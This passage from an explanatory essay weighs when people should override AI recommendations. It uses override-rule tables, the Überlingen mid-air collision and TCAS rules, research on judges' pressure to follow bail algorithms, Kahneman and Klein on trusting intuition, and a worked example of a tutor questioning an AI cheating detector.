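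| Who may override | Right | Wrong | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 48 | 52 | −4 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff with a good record | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Anyone with a documented fact | 16 | 4 | +12 |

In this example, a complete ban on overrides would prevent 52 mistakes but also 48 corrections, which shows why a poor overall record is weak grounds for such a ban. Other numbers would produce a different ranking.

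Requiring a documented fact works only if someone checks the fact. If staff relabelled half of their impressions as facts, 40 more overrides would go through, of which 16 would be right and 24 wrong. The gain would fall from 12 to 4.

The bail study gives some support for relying on people's records, since differences in skill between judges persisted over time. But an office needs about 100 overrides with known outcomes to tell someone who is right in 60% of them from someone who is guessing. A caseworker who overrides the AI twice a month would take four years to reach that number, and the AI would probably have changed by then. Pooling a team's records is faster but hides differences between its members.

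Leaving everyone free to override the AI is easiest to defend when mistakes can be reversed with little trouble, or when useful facts are too varied to list in advance. An office that has never allowed overrides can also do this temporarily to learn which kinds work.

Some organisations may prefer to vary the rule from case to case. The division of X-rays that Agarwal and colleagues propose would in effect ban overrides when the AI is confident that a condition is absent. Another compromise is to allow overrides only from people who are certain. This limits the damage from mistaken overrides, but it would have stopped most of the justified ones in the examples so far.

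### Überlingen and the case for a ban

The best case for forbidding overrides comes from aviation. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. At high altitude, it warns the pilots when another aircraft is about 48 seconds from its closest approach. At 35 seconds it issues an instruction, and if both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS uses a fixed calculation, not a trained model, but its instructions raise the same question of when a person should disobey.

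On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The timeline comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obey |
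| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:13 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is to their right. It is coming from the left |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

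When the first instruction came from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, the Tupolev's copilot objected that it was to climb. The commander answered that the controller "is guiding us down". The crew followed the controller, and the plane collided with another aircraft, killing all 71 people on board the two.

The controller had worse information than TCAS. He was working alone at two screens ten feet apart, and maintenance had disabled his telephone line and the visual part of his own collision alert. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call him. Even under normal conditions, as FlightGlobal explains, a controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS and is less accurate, particularly when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

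The aircraft collided partly because of poor information, but also because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude when they collided, so the controller's instruction might have kept them apart if the Boeing had stayed level. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. The value of obeying a coordinated instruction depends on whether the other party obeys too, so a pilot can't judge an override only by which source is more likely to be right.

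The rules had left that choice open. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, while the Boeing operator's manual put TCAS first. In a letter after the crash, ICAO (2002), the UN's aviation agency, pointed out that its 1997 training guidance already included an instruction for pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict. German investigators still found the published rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

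Stronger international rules took effect in November 2003. The text that ICAO considered that year requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets out the same duty in British law. *Follow the TCAS RA*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, calls for training pilots to comply even if they believe they have seen the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one.

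The ban has exceptions. Pilots may depart from the instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, sudden wind changes or nearby ground take priority over TCAS. Pilots therefore know before take-off which facts can justify an override, and don't have to work that out in the last 35 seconds.

An earlier near-collision in Japan also supports the rule, although it ended with a successful override. In January 2001, a controller mixed up two flight numbers and told the wrong aircraft, a Boeing 747, to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS instructed them to climb, while the other aircraft was descending as its own TCAS instructed. The crews could see each other, which allowed the 747 to avoid a collision by diving beneath the other aircraft at the last moment, but the dive seriously injured nine people on board. The danger arose because the 747's crew had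 disobeyed TCAS.

These reasons for a ban don't apply to most decisions that AI systems advise on. A judge setting bail has more than 35 seconds, may know things the algorithm doesn't, and isn't coordinating with another judge who has been given the opposite instruction. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them understand their limits, guard against over-reliance, and disregard, override or stop them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring.

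### Pressure to comply

People who are allowed to override may still be afraid to. If a judge releases someone against an algorithm's advice and that person commits a crime, the judge will face harder questions than if the algorithm had also recommended release. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this as an extra personal penalty for mistakes made after going against a recommendation.

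Suppose that detaining someone needlessly and releasing someone who commits misconduct are equally bad, with a cost of 1 each. The judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 50%. Now suppose that misconduct after an override costs the judge a further 2 in criticism. When the algorithm recommends detention, her personal threshold becomes

1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2) = 25%

A judge who has weighed everything, including the AI's recommendation, and puts a defendant's risk at 35% should release him. If she detains him instead, her private information has affected her estimate but not her decision.

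McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the loss with a simple example. The judge and the algorithm each see a different score between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and the two scores are unrelated. A defendant will commit misconduct if they add up to 1 or more. The judge sees her own score and the algorithm's recommendation, but not its score. With equal costs and a judge who reasons correctly, their set-up implies these error rates:

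| What the algorithm provides | Errors by a judge under no pressure | Errors by a judge who always complies |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 25% | 25% |
| A recommendation in every case | 12.5% | 25% |
| A recommendation except when its score is in the middle third | 8.3% | 13.9% |

A recommendation halves a judge's error rate if she is under no pressure to follow it, because she combines it with her own score. If she always complies, she makes as many errors as she would without the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some other situations, giving a recommendation is worse than giving none.

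The researchers suggest that an algorithm should withhold its recommendation when it is least certain. In the example, this helps even the judge under no pressure, who can infer from the missing recommendation that the algorithm's score is in the middle. It helps the compliant judge much more, because she then returns to her own information. The researchers also suggest that the algorithm should less often give whichever recommendation people are most afraid to reject.

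An organisation can try to reduce the pressure to follow the AI. If staff have to write a justification only when they override, following the AI becomes the easier choice even when it is wrong. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that difference. Managers can also review a sample of cases in which staff followed the AI and it was wrong, since those errors otherwise attract no attention. The pressure can also come from outside the organisation. Judges facing re-election, for example, became much more willing to follow recommendations to detain.

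### When an intuition deserves trust

The benefits office's hardest cases were the 80 in which staff had only an impression. Some impressions are very valuable. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, agreed on two conditions for trusting them. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had long enough to learn those cues, with prompt and clear feedback.

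A nurse on a ward for premature babies can have both dependable cues and prompt feedback. Babies who are developing an infection show subtle signs, and the nurse soon learns which of them were ill. A stock picker has little of either, because prices depend on so much that no dependable cue may exist. A bail judge is somewhere in between. She may hear about people she released who went on to commit crimes, but she never learns how the people she detained would have behaved.

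Kahneman and Klein also agreed that how sure an intuition feels is a poor guide to whether it is right. A supervisor deciding whether to allow an override based on an impression should therefore ask what experience the person has with similar cases and how those cases turned out. The same person may have relevant experience for one kind of judgment but not another. An experienced caseworker may have learned to recognise forged payslips, because colleagues can soon confirm whether a payslip is forged, but not to predict who will still be in work five years later.

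### Questions for the person deciding

Suppose a university's AI detector gives a 90% chance that a student had an AI write his essay, and recommends sending him to a disciplinary panel. His tutor has doubts. She could work through the decision as follows, again with made-up numbers.

1. *Does anyone need me to follow the AI immediately?* No. The tutor has a week, and nobody is relying on her to act at the same moment. In an aircraft, she would stop here and follow the instruction.
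2. *Is the AI's score sound for this kind of case?* The developer checked the detector on recent essays from the same course, where 90% scores were right 90% of the time. If it had checked only essays from a place where cheating was much more common, she would first have to correct for the base rate.
3. *What do I know that the AI didn't use?* The detector received only the finished essay. The tutor has seen three handwritten drafts, in which the student tried two arguments and abandoned them. She also finds the final prose suspiciously smooth, but the detector has already judged that prose, so she leaves her impression of it out.
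4. *How strong would that information have to be to change the decision?* The university considers a false accusation three times as bad as a missed case of cheating, so it wants referrals only when the chance of cheating is above 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The detector's odds are 9 to 1. Among students with this score, drafts like these would have to be more than three times as common for honest students as for cheats.
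5. *Is it that strong?* The tutor thinks they are about 20 times as common, because someone who had an AI write the essay would seldom invent a trail of failed arguments. That brings the odds of cheating down to 9 to 20, or 31%. She is now 69% sure that the student wrote the essay, which is less confident than the detector was that he didn't, and she should override it. If the true figure is only five times, the chance of cheating is 64%, and she still shouldn't refer him.
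6. *Can I cheaply find out more?* She can ask the student why he gave up his first argument. A good answer would make her more confident, and a blank look might bring the odds back above 3 to 1.
7. *What should I write down?* She records the detector's score, her own estimate and the drafts before she speaks to him. If the truth comes out later, the department can then check whether drafts were as good a reason as she thought.
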